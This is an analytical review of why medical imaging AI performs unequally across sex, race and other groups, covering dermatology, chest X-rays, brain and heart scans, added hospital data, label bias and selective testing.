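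Their dermatology data came from 16,530 American cases covering 27 conditions. To test the method under difficult conditions, they removed cases until one sex had at most 100 in the training set. Adding synthetic images then raised sensitivity to three high-risk skin cancers by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on images from Australia. On the Australian images, the gap between men and women shrank by a factor of 7.5.

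This result is impressive, but it concerns sex rather than skin tone. A lesion may look much the same on a man and a woman with similar skin, so an image generator can learn most of what it needs from images of the larger group. It has to learn more to produce a convincing melanoma on dark skin if its training data included hardly any examples.

The generator was also trained on unlabelled pictures from Australia and Colombia, so it added information that the diagnostic model's training set lacked. Ktena and colleagues found that real images remained more important in dermatology than in their tests on chest X-rays and tissue slides. They recommend synthetic images only as a complement to further data collection, and warn that a biased generator could widen gaps.

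Shabu and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the 1,407 dark-skin images in their ISIC collection and used it to generate 808 more. A classifier trained on the enlarged collection was 92.14% accurate.

That figure is weak evidence about whether the gap closed. The test set included both real images and synthetic ones from the same generator that had supplied the classifier's training data. The task was to separate lesions that arise from pigment cells from all others, which puts melanoma in the same class as a harmless mole. About 82% of the original images showed lesions that don't arise from pigment cells, so always giving that answer would have scored about 82% on them. The researchers also trained models to outline lesions, and those models improved on real images they had not seen before, which suggests that the synthetic images contain some useful information.

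### Which images would help?

Images of dark skin can teach a model how a disease looks on dark skin if they show the disease and have the right label. Dermatologists may not be able to provide that label from photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists, with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience, to judge every DDI image, and took the majority verdict. According to the preprint's results table, the dermatologists recognised 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin.

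The preprint's main text gives these figures as 72% and 59%, but the very low p-value beside them fits only the larger difference in the table, so the table is probably right. Part of the difference came from uncommon cancers. On common diseases alone, the dermatologists recognised 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin, though the second figure is based on only 16 cancers, of which they recognised ten. The dermatologists had no medical history and could not examine the patient, so the numbers don't measure how well they would do in a clinic.

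If the table is right, a developer who buys more photographs and has dermatologists label them by eye would end up with training data that labels more than half of the cancers on dark skin as harmless. Similar mistakes could also hide a performance gap during testing. Rikhye and colleagues judged Google's model against a panel that worked from photographs and medical histories, so if the model and the panel made the same mistake on dark skin, the model's answer would have counted as correct.

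The fine-tuned models avoided this problem because they were trained on biopsy results. On dark skin, their AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.77 were well above the dermatologists' 0.62. Even a model that is accurate on both light and dark skin may not help every patient equally. In *Deep learning aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease*, such a model made generalists more accurate but widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin.

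Biopsy-confirmed images of dark skin take a long time to collect. Daneshjou and colleagues searched a decade of biopsies from patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and ended up with 48 cancers on skin of types V and VI. At the rate they found common cancers on dark skin, a single centre would need about 60 years to find 100 of them, so a developer who wants a reliable answer will have to combine records from many hospitals.

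## Why do gaps remain when groups are equally represented, and can added data do harm?

In the dermatology experiments, equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images did not produce equal accuracy, but the collections were too small to show why. Two much larger public collections of chest X-rays record each patient's sex, so researchers can vary the share of women in the training data and measure the effect on each sex.

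### Changing the share of women

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. They trained the same kind of neural network on sets of equal size in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. The men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in how common the diseases were could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images and tested every model on men and women separately.

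Models trained on one sex performed worse on the other. When a sex supplied only 25% of the training images, models performed significantly worse on that sex, on average, than with a balanced set. Raising that share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, so models performed about as well on women's images with a half-male training set as with an all-female set of the same size. The pattern held for two other kinds of network and for the second collection, CheXpert.

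Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe the performance loss for the under-represented sex as not large. The paper shows its AUROCs in charts, without exact values.

These results support the claim that coverage matters, but models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for two conditions. These were pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse, and pleural thickening, a thickening of the lung's lining. Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021), in *Assessing Bias in Medical AI*, point out that the pneumothorax result is odd because the best model for women was also the worst for men, yet it still diagnosed men more accurately than women. Petersen and colleagues note that the gap was even wider with equal numbers of each sex, and no disease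 clearly showed the opposite pattern.

### Breast tissue or chest drains?

Ganz and colleagues suggested that the cause was breast tissue, which hides part of the chest on an X-ray. If so, women's images would be noisier, and adding more of them would not remove the gap, though a clearer kind of scan might.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation on both collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023). Some patients had more than 80 X-rays and others had only one, so the researchers used one image per patient to stop a few people from dominating the training. They then cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

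Their comparison of the two collections is even stronger evidence against the breast-tissue explanation. In the NIH images, models diagnosed pneumothorax better in men, whatever the share of women in training, but in CheXpert they did better in women. When Weng and colleagues also tested models on the collection they weren't trained on, a large gap appeared only on the NIH images, whichever collection had supplied the training data. Women's anatomy doesn't differ between hospitals, so the cause is probably how the hospitals produced or labelled the images.

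Inputs may still be noisier for some groups in other settings. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), a review, notes that differences in breast density may make breast cancer harder to diagnose in some groups of women.

For pneumothorax, the likely cause is the chest drain, a plastic tube that doctors often insert to treat the condition. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain, which can be much easier to spot than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the drain is using a shortcut, a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models did worse on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain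 and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The first group needs the software most, because anyone with a drain has already seen a doctor about the condition.

A shortcut can produce a gap between men and women even if the model treats them identically. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases with a drain and 50% without one, in both sexes. If 60% of the men's cases show a drain but only 30% of the women's do, the model will detect 74% of cases in men and 62% in women. Doubling the number of women's X-rays would not change this 12-point gap if 30% of the new cases also showed a drain.

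In the tutorial *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) report that the gap between the sexes disappeared when researchers chose CheXpert test images so that drains were equally common in men and women. The tutorial adds that this does not prove that drains caused the gap, since drains could occur alongside some other feature that the model uses. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which digitally removing drains from X-rays made a model less confident that the patient had a pneumothorax. Drains are also a plausible explanation for the men's advantage in the NIH images, but the evidence there is weaker because the balanced test used CheXpert, where women had the advantage.

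Nobody has a complete list of such cues. Researchers can look for unknown ones by grouping similar images and comparing the groups on which a model does unusually well with those on which it does unusually badly. The tutorial applies this method to atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without it, cables from a heart monitor appeared in 90% of the images in the group on which the model did best and 5% in the group on which it did worst. The researchers had not suspected that the cables were a cue.

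### Equal numbers, unequal disease

A model can use a patient's sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. MIT researchers found that models trained to detect three chest conditions could also predict a patient's gender, race and age from the X-ray. If most of the ill people in a training set are men, a model can improve its score by treating signs of being male as signs of disease, even when the set has as many women as men.

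Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, isolated this effect using calf-muscle images from 147 people. Some had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. The images were made with photoacoustic tomography, which sends light into the body and records the sound it produces. Every training set had 24 men and 24 women, and 24 of the 48 people were ill. The researchers changed only how the illness was distributed between the sexes, from half of each sex being ill to every man being ill and every woman healthy.

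Models trained on the even distribution performed about equally well on every test set. Models trained on the extreme distribution did well when the test set had the same skew, but their AUROC fell by 0.21 on a test set where illness was equally common in both sexes. The tendency to miss disease more often in women than in men also generally grew with the skew in the training data.

The size of the fall is uncertain because each test set had only 24 people, but the mechanism is convincing. A developer who only counted men and women would have approved all of these training sets. The remedy here is to add data from ill women and healthy men. Coverage therefore has to include each combination of subgroup and diagnosis, as Larrazabal and colleagues ensured by matching the number of cases.

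A shortcut can also hide a gap. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained models to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using 11 mixes of male and female patients, and found that the mix had a slight effect. But all of their COVID-19 images came from one hospital group, while the images of healthy people and other pneumonias came from the NIH collection. A model could have scored well by recognising which collection an image came from, which would have worked equally well for men and women. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the share of women doesn't matter.

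### Why do Alzheimer's models do worse on men?

On brain scans, the share of women in the training data matters less than on chest X-rays, and the gap usually favours women. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of detecting Alzheimer's disease. One was a neural network that used the whole scan. The other was logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, which used only age and the volumes of the space inside the skull and of two brain regions that shrink in Alzheimer's disease. Each model had data from 379 people, and the share of women again ranged from 0% to 100%.

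The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on the simple formula, which was also more accurate on average than the network. The network improved slightly for both men and women when more women were included. All the significant trends came from a harder test, predicting which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease within five years.

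It seems strange that men would benefit when women replace them in the training data. In their later paper on equal performance, Petersen and colleagues suggest that the disease may look similar in both sexes but show more clearly in women, so the model would learn more from a woman's scan than from a man's. They also think allocation mattered less here than in chest X-rays because men's and women's brain scans are more alike, especially after software aligns them to a common template.

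In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) balanced their data by sex and age and measured the gap that remained, rather than varying the share of women. From a pool of 573 people, they drew ten overlapping samples of 432, each including 126 people with Alzheimer's disease.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.862 |
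| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Healthy people correctly identified | 91.4% | 87.0% |

No single cut-off would make the model equally accurate for both sexes. Differences in severity of illness don't seem to explain the gap either. Men and women had similar scores on two of three clinical scales, and on the third the men sometimes scored as slightly more ill, which should have made them easier to diagnose.

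One possible explanation is that the gap has a cause the data doesn't record. Earlier research suggests that men can have more Alzheimer's-related damage than women before they show symptoms. If so, some of the healthy men in the study had brains that looked like those of patients, and the scans didn't show what protected them. More scans of men would not supply that information. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest examining levels of amyloid beta and tau, two proteins linked to the disease. The 2025 tutorial gives a similar example from cardiology, where women's heart attacks often result from disease in very small blood vessels that current standard tests can't detect.

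The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Each test set included only 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, about nine of them men. The researchers trained 50 models, but all 50 drew on the same pool of 573 people, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values imply. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers halved the training data, which suggests the model still had too few examples. Men's brains may simply vary more and so require more scans.

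Gaps like this can be specific to one disease. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a lung-disease study that used training sets of equal size for each sex. The AUROC for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was 0.936 for women and 0.885 for men, but the asthma model showed no significant gap.

### Heart scans, where race mattered and sex did not

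Cardiologists use software to outline the heart's chambers and muscle on a scan, a task called segmentation. Researchers usually score it with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area in the software's outline + area in the expert's outline)

A score of 1 means the two outlines match perfectly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained a model on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The data were 52% male and 81% white. Average Dice scores were nearly the same for men (0.914) and women (0.913), but differed for white people (0.924), Asian people (0.883) and Black people (0.860). Age, weight, blood pressure and other characteristics did not explain the difference between racial groups.

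In *A systematic study of race and sex bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) then varied the mix of people in the training sets. Each set had 176 people, and the table gives median Dice scores from three separate experiments.

| Share of the first group in training | Black / white | Asian / white | Female / male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 / 0.953 | 0.912 / 0.944 | 0.955 / 0.954 |
| 25% | 0.956 / 0.954 | 0.955 / 0.944 | 0.957 / 0.963 |
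| 50% | 0.964 / 0.952 | 0.972 / 0.944 | 0.957 / 0.959 |
| 100% | 0.970 / 0.928 | 0.974 / 0.913 | 0.959 / 0.960 |

Replacing 44 of the 176 white people in the training data with Black people closed the gap without lowering the score for white people. This is one of the clearest successes for better coverage in medical imaging. Yet the scores were closest when Black people made up a quarter of the data. When Black or Asian people were as numerous as white people, the model did better on them than on white people. Lee and colleagues think white people's hearts may vary more, which would make them harder to outline. Varying the share of women had no significant effect.

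The number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Puyol-Antón and colleagues had 190 Black people in their training and validation data, over four times as many as the 44 whose data closed the gap in the later study. Their model still did much worse on Black people. Those 190 were only 4% of the data, so they had little influence on the average error that training minimises. The comparison is rough, since one study reports means and the other medians, but it suggests that giving the existing scans more weight might have helped as much as collecting new ones.

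It is less clear how much these gaps would matter to a patient. Doctors use the outlines to calculate measurements such as the ejection fraction, the share of blood a chamber pumps out with each beat. In the first study, the average error in the left chamber's ejection fraction was 2.1 percentage points for white people, 3.3 for Black people and 4.0 for Asian people. In the second study, Lee and colleagues found no clear racial pattern in such measurements, even where the Dice scores differed.

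### How can more data make a model worse?

Adding data can lower accuracy for the people it was meant to help, particularly when the data comes from another source. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied health datasets that combine records from several sources. Adding a source sometimes reduced accuracy both overall and for the worst-served subgroup, and it had unpredictable effects on fairness. They attribute this to a trade-off in which more records make a model's estimates more stable, but records from a different population pull those estimates away from the right answer for local patients. This difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

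An invented example shows when the harm from added data outweighs the benefit. A hospital estimates how often patients with a certain faint shadow on their X-ray are ill, using the share of its past patients with that shadow who were ill. The true rate is 30% there and 50% at a second hospital, which treats sicker people. The table gives the expected squared error of the first hospital's estimate.

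| Records from the first hospital | Error using only these | Error after adding as many from the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

With only five records, the hospital's own estimate is so unstable that even misleading data improve it. But the estimate is already good with 100 records, and the added data pull it towards 40%, making its error about five times as large.

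Adding data from a single source can therefore help a large subgroup and harm a small one, or the reverse. If the second hospital differs from the first only in how it treats Black patients, its records will improve the estimates for white patients and may worsen those for Black patients.

### Adding records between 12 hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on real intensive-care records from the 12 hospitals in a large American database that each had more than 2,000 patient stays. For each hospital, they trained three kinds of model on 1,000 records and tested them on 400. They then added 1,000 training records from either the same hospital or one other hospital, and measured how accuracy changed for white patients, Black patients and patients classed as "Other".

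Adding records affected subgroups differently. At hospital 458, records from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients categorized as Other. At hospital 420, accuracy improved overall and for white patients, but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients and those categorized as Other, even with some additions from hospital 420 itself.

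The researchers then checked three common-sense rules for choosing a source:

- Choose the hospital where the subgroup makes up the largest share of patients. There was no statistically significant relationship between the change in a subgroup's share of the training data and the change in its accuracy.
- Choose the hospital with the most records from the subgroup. Adding more of the subgroup's records did not reliably produce larger gains, even when the researchers added only those records and left out everyone else's.
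- Choose the hospital whose patients are most similar. The researchers measured similarity by how easily a model could tell two hospitals' records apart, and this did not predict the gains either.

Tan and colleagues had more success with a fourth measure, the difference between the share of a subgroup that the model predicted would have the outcome and the share that did. Sources that reduced this difference tended to improve accuracy for minority subgroups. The link is partly arithmetic, because if a model predicts that 20% of a subgroup will die and 8% do, at least 12% of its predictions for that subgroup must be wrong. A hospital can use this measure only if it already knows the outcomes of enough local patients in the subgroup.

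Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the finished models using 200 extra records they had set aside. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst sources.

| Source added | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
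| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

They conclude that combining added data with recalibration generally works best. Their figures clearly support this only for white patients, who gained even with the worst source. For Black patients, recalibration made both the best and worst results worse. For Other patients, it improved the best result but increased a loss of 3.4 points to 13.0. This is probably because most of the 200 records used for recalibration came from white patients, so the adjustment suited them but not necessarily the other groups.

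The "best" row also overstates how well data selection works, because Tan and colleagues identified the best source after seeing the test results, which a hospital choosing in advance couldn't do. Even if every source were equally useful, chance would make some look good and others bad. The results for Black patients without recalibration range from 4.1 points below zero to 4.2 above it, and they look much like what chance would produce.

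Small samples are a problem throughout the study. Patients labeled "Other" make up about 5% of hospital 458's records, so a test set of 400 would include about 21 of them, and one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by nearly five points. The researchers averaged results over five divisions of the data, which helps only somewhat. They also ran the experiment on three types of admission at a Boston hospital. The largest loss there was 4.2 points of accuracy for Black patients, after emergency patients' records were added to a model for urgent admissions. But the urgent data included only 17 Black patients, so that loss amounts to less than one patient.

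### Do these results count against collecting local data?

These results are mainly evidence against pooling whatever records are available. Most of the additions Tan and colleagues tested were small and came from hospitals with different patients and practices. When the extra 1,000 records came from the same hospital, accuracy generally improved overall and within subgroups, although records from some other hospital usually improved it more. The study therefore doesn't refute the advice to collect good data from the people a system will serve. The heart-scan experiments, which used one imaging protocol at every centre, show that this can work well.

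But many hospitals cannot follow this advice for their smallest subgroups. Hospital 338 had 41 Black patients among 2,762 stays. At that rate, it would need about 67,000 stays to collect 1,000 records from Black patients, while hospital 443 already had 1,352. Borrowing records is the only realistic way for hospital 338 to get that many, but it would struggle to tell whether they had helped. Even if it used all 41 of its own Black patients as a test set, an accuracy of about 90% would have a margin of error of ±9 points, which is larger than most of the changes that Tan and colleagues measured.

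## What happens when the labels are wrong more often for one group?

If a hospital adds another hospital's records to its training data, it also adds that hospital's diagnoses, including the wrong ones. More data can make up for random mistakes, but a model will learn systematic ones no matter how much data it is trained on.

Suppose 80% of people with a certain pattern on their X-ray are ill, in both subgroups, A and B. If a clerk swaps one label in ten at random, in either direction, the records will show 74% of them as ill, and a model that flags anyone with an estimated chance of illness above 50% will still flag these people.

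Now suppose the clerk makes no mistakes, but doctors miss 10% of the ill people in A and 40% in B. The records will show 72% of the people with this pattern as ill in A and 48% in B. The model will then flag people in A but not people in B with the same X-ray. In general,

recorded risk = true risk × (1 − share of ill people missed)

so a person in B needs a true risk of 83% to reach a recorded risk of 50%. Petersen and colleagues use the term label bias for any labelling error that is not completely random within a subgroup.

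### Why the test set does not reveal it

Suppose subgroups A and B each have 1,000 ill people, but doctors record the illness for 900 of those in A and 600 of those in B. The table compares a model that copies the records perfectly with one that flags every ill person and no healthy ones.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as ill | 900 | 600 |
| Copying model: sensitivity on recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
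| Copying model: sensitivity against the truth | 90% | 60% |
| Perfect model: sensitivity against the truth | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect model: apparent false alarms | 100 | 400 |

With ten times as much data, each subgroup would have 10,000 ill people, of whom 9,000 would be recorded as ill in A and 6,000 in B, so every percentage would stay the same. Testing against these labels also favours the wrong model. The copying model appears to make no errors, while the unrecorded cases that the perfect model correctly identifies are counted as false alarms, four times as many in B as in A. A firm that trusted its test labels would reject the perfect model as both less accurate and less fair.

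### When does a model learn the bias?

A model can apply different standards to groups A and B only if it can distinguish them. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how much this matters using eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute. They first trained models to predict the attribute from the image. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one subgroup as healthy, trained models to detect disease using the altered labels, and tested them against the original labels.

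The wrong labels did no statistically significant harm when the AUROC for predicting the attribute was below 0.9. In those cases, the models could not learn a separate rule for the mislabelled subgroup, so correct labels from the other subgroup mostly outweighed the wrong ones. When the attribute was easier to predict, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled subgroup.

More data can therefore dilute label bias, but only if the added examples are correctly labelled and come from the other subgroup, and the two subgroups look alike to the model. Chest X-rays don't meet the second condition, because models could predict age, race and sex from them with AUROCs above 0.9.

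Wrong labels can do further damage when a developer uses them to choose the cut-off. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to sort mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. Their subgroups were three makes of scanner, which a model could tell apart perfectly. They mislabelled one make at a time, changing 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories to non-dense. They then set a single cut-off that gave false alarms on 10% of the non-dense images in a separate validation set. The table shows sensitivity for the mislabelled make, measured against the original labels.

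| Make with wrong labels | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and in setting the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (89% of images) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE (8%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm (3%) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

When the validation labels are wrong, some correctly detected dense breasts count as false alarms. The developer has to raise the cut-off to bring the apparent false-alarm rate down to 10%, and in Hologic's case the model then misses almost half of the dense images. Correct validation labels nearly solve the problem for Hologic but help much less for GE and Fujifilm, because Hologic's images largely determine the shared cut-off. Fujifilm's false-alarm rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which suggests that a lower cut-off for its images alone would recover much of the lost sensitivity. The experiment assumes that the original labels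 were right, and scanner makes may not behave like groups of people.

The same problem can affect outlines. According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the most common label bias in medical outlining is drawing a structure consistently too small or too large. A model that reproduced such outlines for one subgroup would get an excellent Dice score when scored against them.

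### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Labels can also be wrong because the standard behind them suits one group better than another. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on the five-step Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which came from studies of white British populations decades ago. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, and researchers have often looked for the cause outside the knee, for example in stress.

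Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, examined whether the X-rays showed something the grades missed. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain each patient reported in each knee. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and other features, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns, but they chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

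They tested it on 1,295 other people. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points after adjusting for the radiologists' grade, and 6.1 after adjusting for the network's prediction. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% interval 3% to 16%) and the network for 43% (33% to 56%). The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

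The network's predictions remained informative after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and they tracked pain better than the grade did within every group. This suggests that the network wasn't merely detecting patients' race and predicting more pain for Black patients. The result also held at new locations. When the researchers trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

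The researchers then retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that kept the Black patients and left out some of the others. The grade accounted for roughly 9% of the racial gap. Training on the new label raised that share to about 20% even without Black patients (2.3 times as much as the grade), and including them raised it to just over 40% (4.9 times as much, on average).

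Better coverage without the new label would have achieved little, because a network that exactly reproduced the radiologists' grades would account for the same 9% no matter how many Black patients were in its training data.

Reported pain is not a perfect label either. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. Using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement from 11% to 22%, but the study did not test whether surgery would help these patients.

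### The dispute over underdiagnosis

In the knee study, researchers could check the radiologists' readings against what patients reported. Researchers working on chest X-rays had no second source to check their labels against, which led to a dispute.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. They measured how often the models labelled ill patients "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The NIH collection was an exception, with more underdiagnosis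 in men and in people over 80, although it had few test images of people over 80.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that the models leaned towards calling patients in these groups healthy. If lower accuracy were the only problem, the models would also have mistaken more healthy people in these groups for ill ones, but they did so less often.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that doctors' missed diagnoses need not be the cause. The models used one cut-off for everyone, but healthy X-rays were more common in some groups. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. With a shared cut-off, a model will tend to classify more of the younger women as healthy, and so to miss disease more often and raise fewer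 false alarms among them. A developer can correct this by reweighting the data or changing the cut-offs. If doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the developer would need new labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that the training and test labels came from the same records. If the models had copied doctors' biased diagnoses, the test might have shown no gap, as in the worked example. Anyone who interprets the gap as underdiagnosis has to trust the test labels, but then the training labels are equally trustworthy and the models can't have learned the bias from them. The labels were also noisy, because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports.

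The point about healthy X-rays is the stronger objection, because it predicts the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. As Bernhardt and colleagues also point out, even a fair model could show gaps, since it would detect disease the doctors had missed. But those gaps would be extra false alarms in the underdiagnosed groups, like the 400 in the worked example, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in those groups.

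Neither objection shows that the models are safe to use, and Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the models are fair. If most recorded illness is real, software that classifies these patients as healthy could delay their care, whatever causes the error.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the separate problem of confounding in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly on elderly people. If a larger share of the women than of the men are elderly, the model will seem to be worse for women. Seyyed-Kalantari's team published a reply to Bernhardt and colleagues, but measuring how much of the gap comes from doctors' missed diagnoses would require labels from an independent source. The team had already acknowledged in its original study that the labels might contain the same bias as the models.

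Newer models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC differ by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Healthy X-rays are probably much more common among younger women, so the objection about a shared cut-off may apply here too.

### When only some people get the test

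Doctors can also miss a disease because they never test for it. The hospital then records the outcome only for the patients its doctors chose to test, a problem known as selective labels. Developers often label everyone else as healthy because checking charts by hand is too expensive for a large database.

Unequal testing does not always create a gap. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, used proofs and simulated patients to work out when it does:

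- If the two groups have the same symptoms and the same risks, testing one group less creates no gap in AUROC. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it underestimates the risk in both.
- If one group is at higher risk, testing that group too little creates a gap. Testing the lower-risk group too little hardly matters, because it has fewer cases to miss. In the simulation, the AUROC gap was then at most 0.01.
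- If the disease shows itself differently in the two groups, as heart attacks can in men and women, a gap can appear when doctors choose whom to test by signs that suit one group better.

In real hospitals, much of the difference in testing may reflect differences between patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined 878,134 emergency visits by Black and white adults in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, white patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. The researchers then paired visits by Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same urgency score. These are the Boston testing rates after matching:

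| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The differences in Ann Arbor were similar. They are far smaller than the invented gap between 90% and 60%, and they run in both directions, so records might undercount infections in Black patients and heart damage in white patients. The study can't show whether the missing tests would have found any disease. Matching could hide some bias if nurses underestimate the urgency of Black patients' complaints, but the results were similar when the researchers left out the urgency score.

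Selective labels can reverse a model's ranking, which is worse than weakening the model. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart disease that doesn't show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Among 1,000 people with a normal ECG, doctors test 90 of the 100 who have the disease, because of their symptoms, and 45 of the 900 who don't. Two-thirds of the tested people are therefore ill, compared with only about 1% of the untested. Among 1,000 people with an abnormal ECG, 40% are ill and doctors test nearly everyone. A model trained only on tested patients will rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one.

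In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found signs of this in data from an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUROCs for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

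The two figures measure different outcomes, which could explain part of the fall. But the researchers had trained models on Chinese data to detect three kinds of heart attack, and these scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and 30-day outcome. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

Data from more catheterised patients would not solve this. Schubert and colleagues ran a simulation using exact probabilities in place of a trained model, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The ranking still reversed when testing was selective, but not when it was random. They compared tested and untested patients rather than demographic groups. However, if doctors test one group less, a larger share of that group will be among the patients for whom the model fails.

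### What does it cost to correct the labels?

Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy for systematic misdiagnosis, and perhaps the only one. The new labels have to come from a different kind of evidence, such as a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's own report, because a second reader of the same image may repeat the first reader's mistakes. Dermatologists might do this with photographs of cancers on dark skin.

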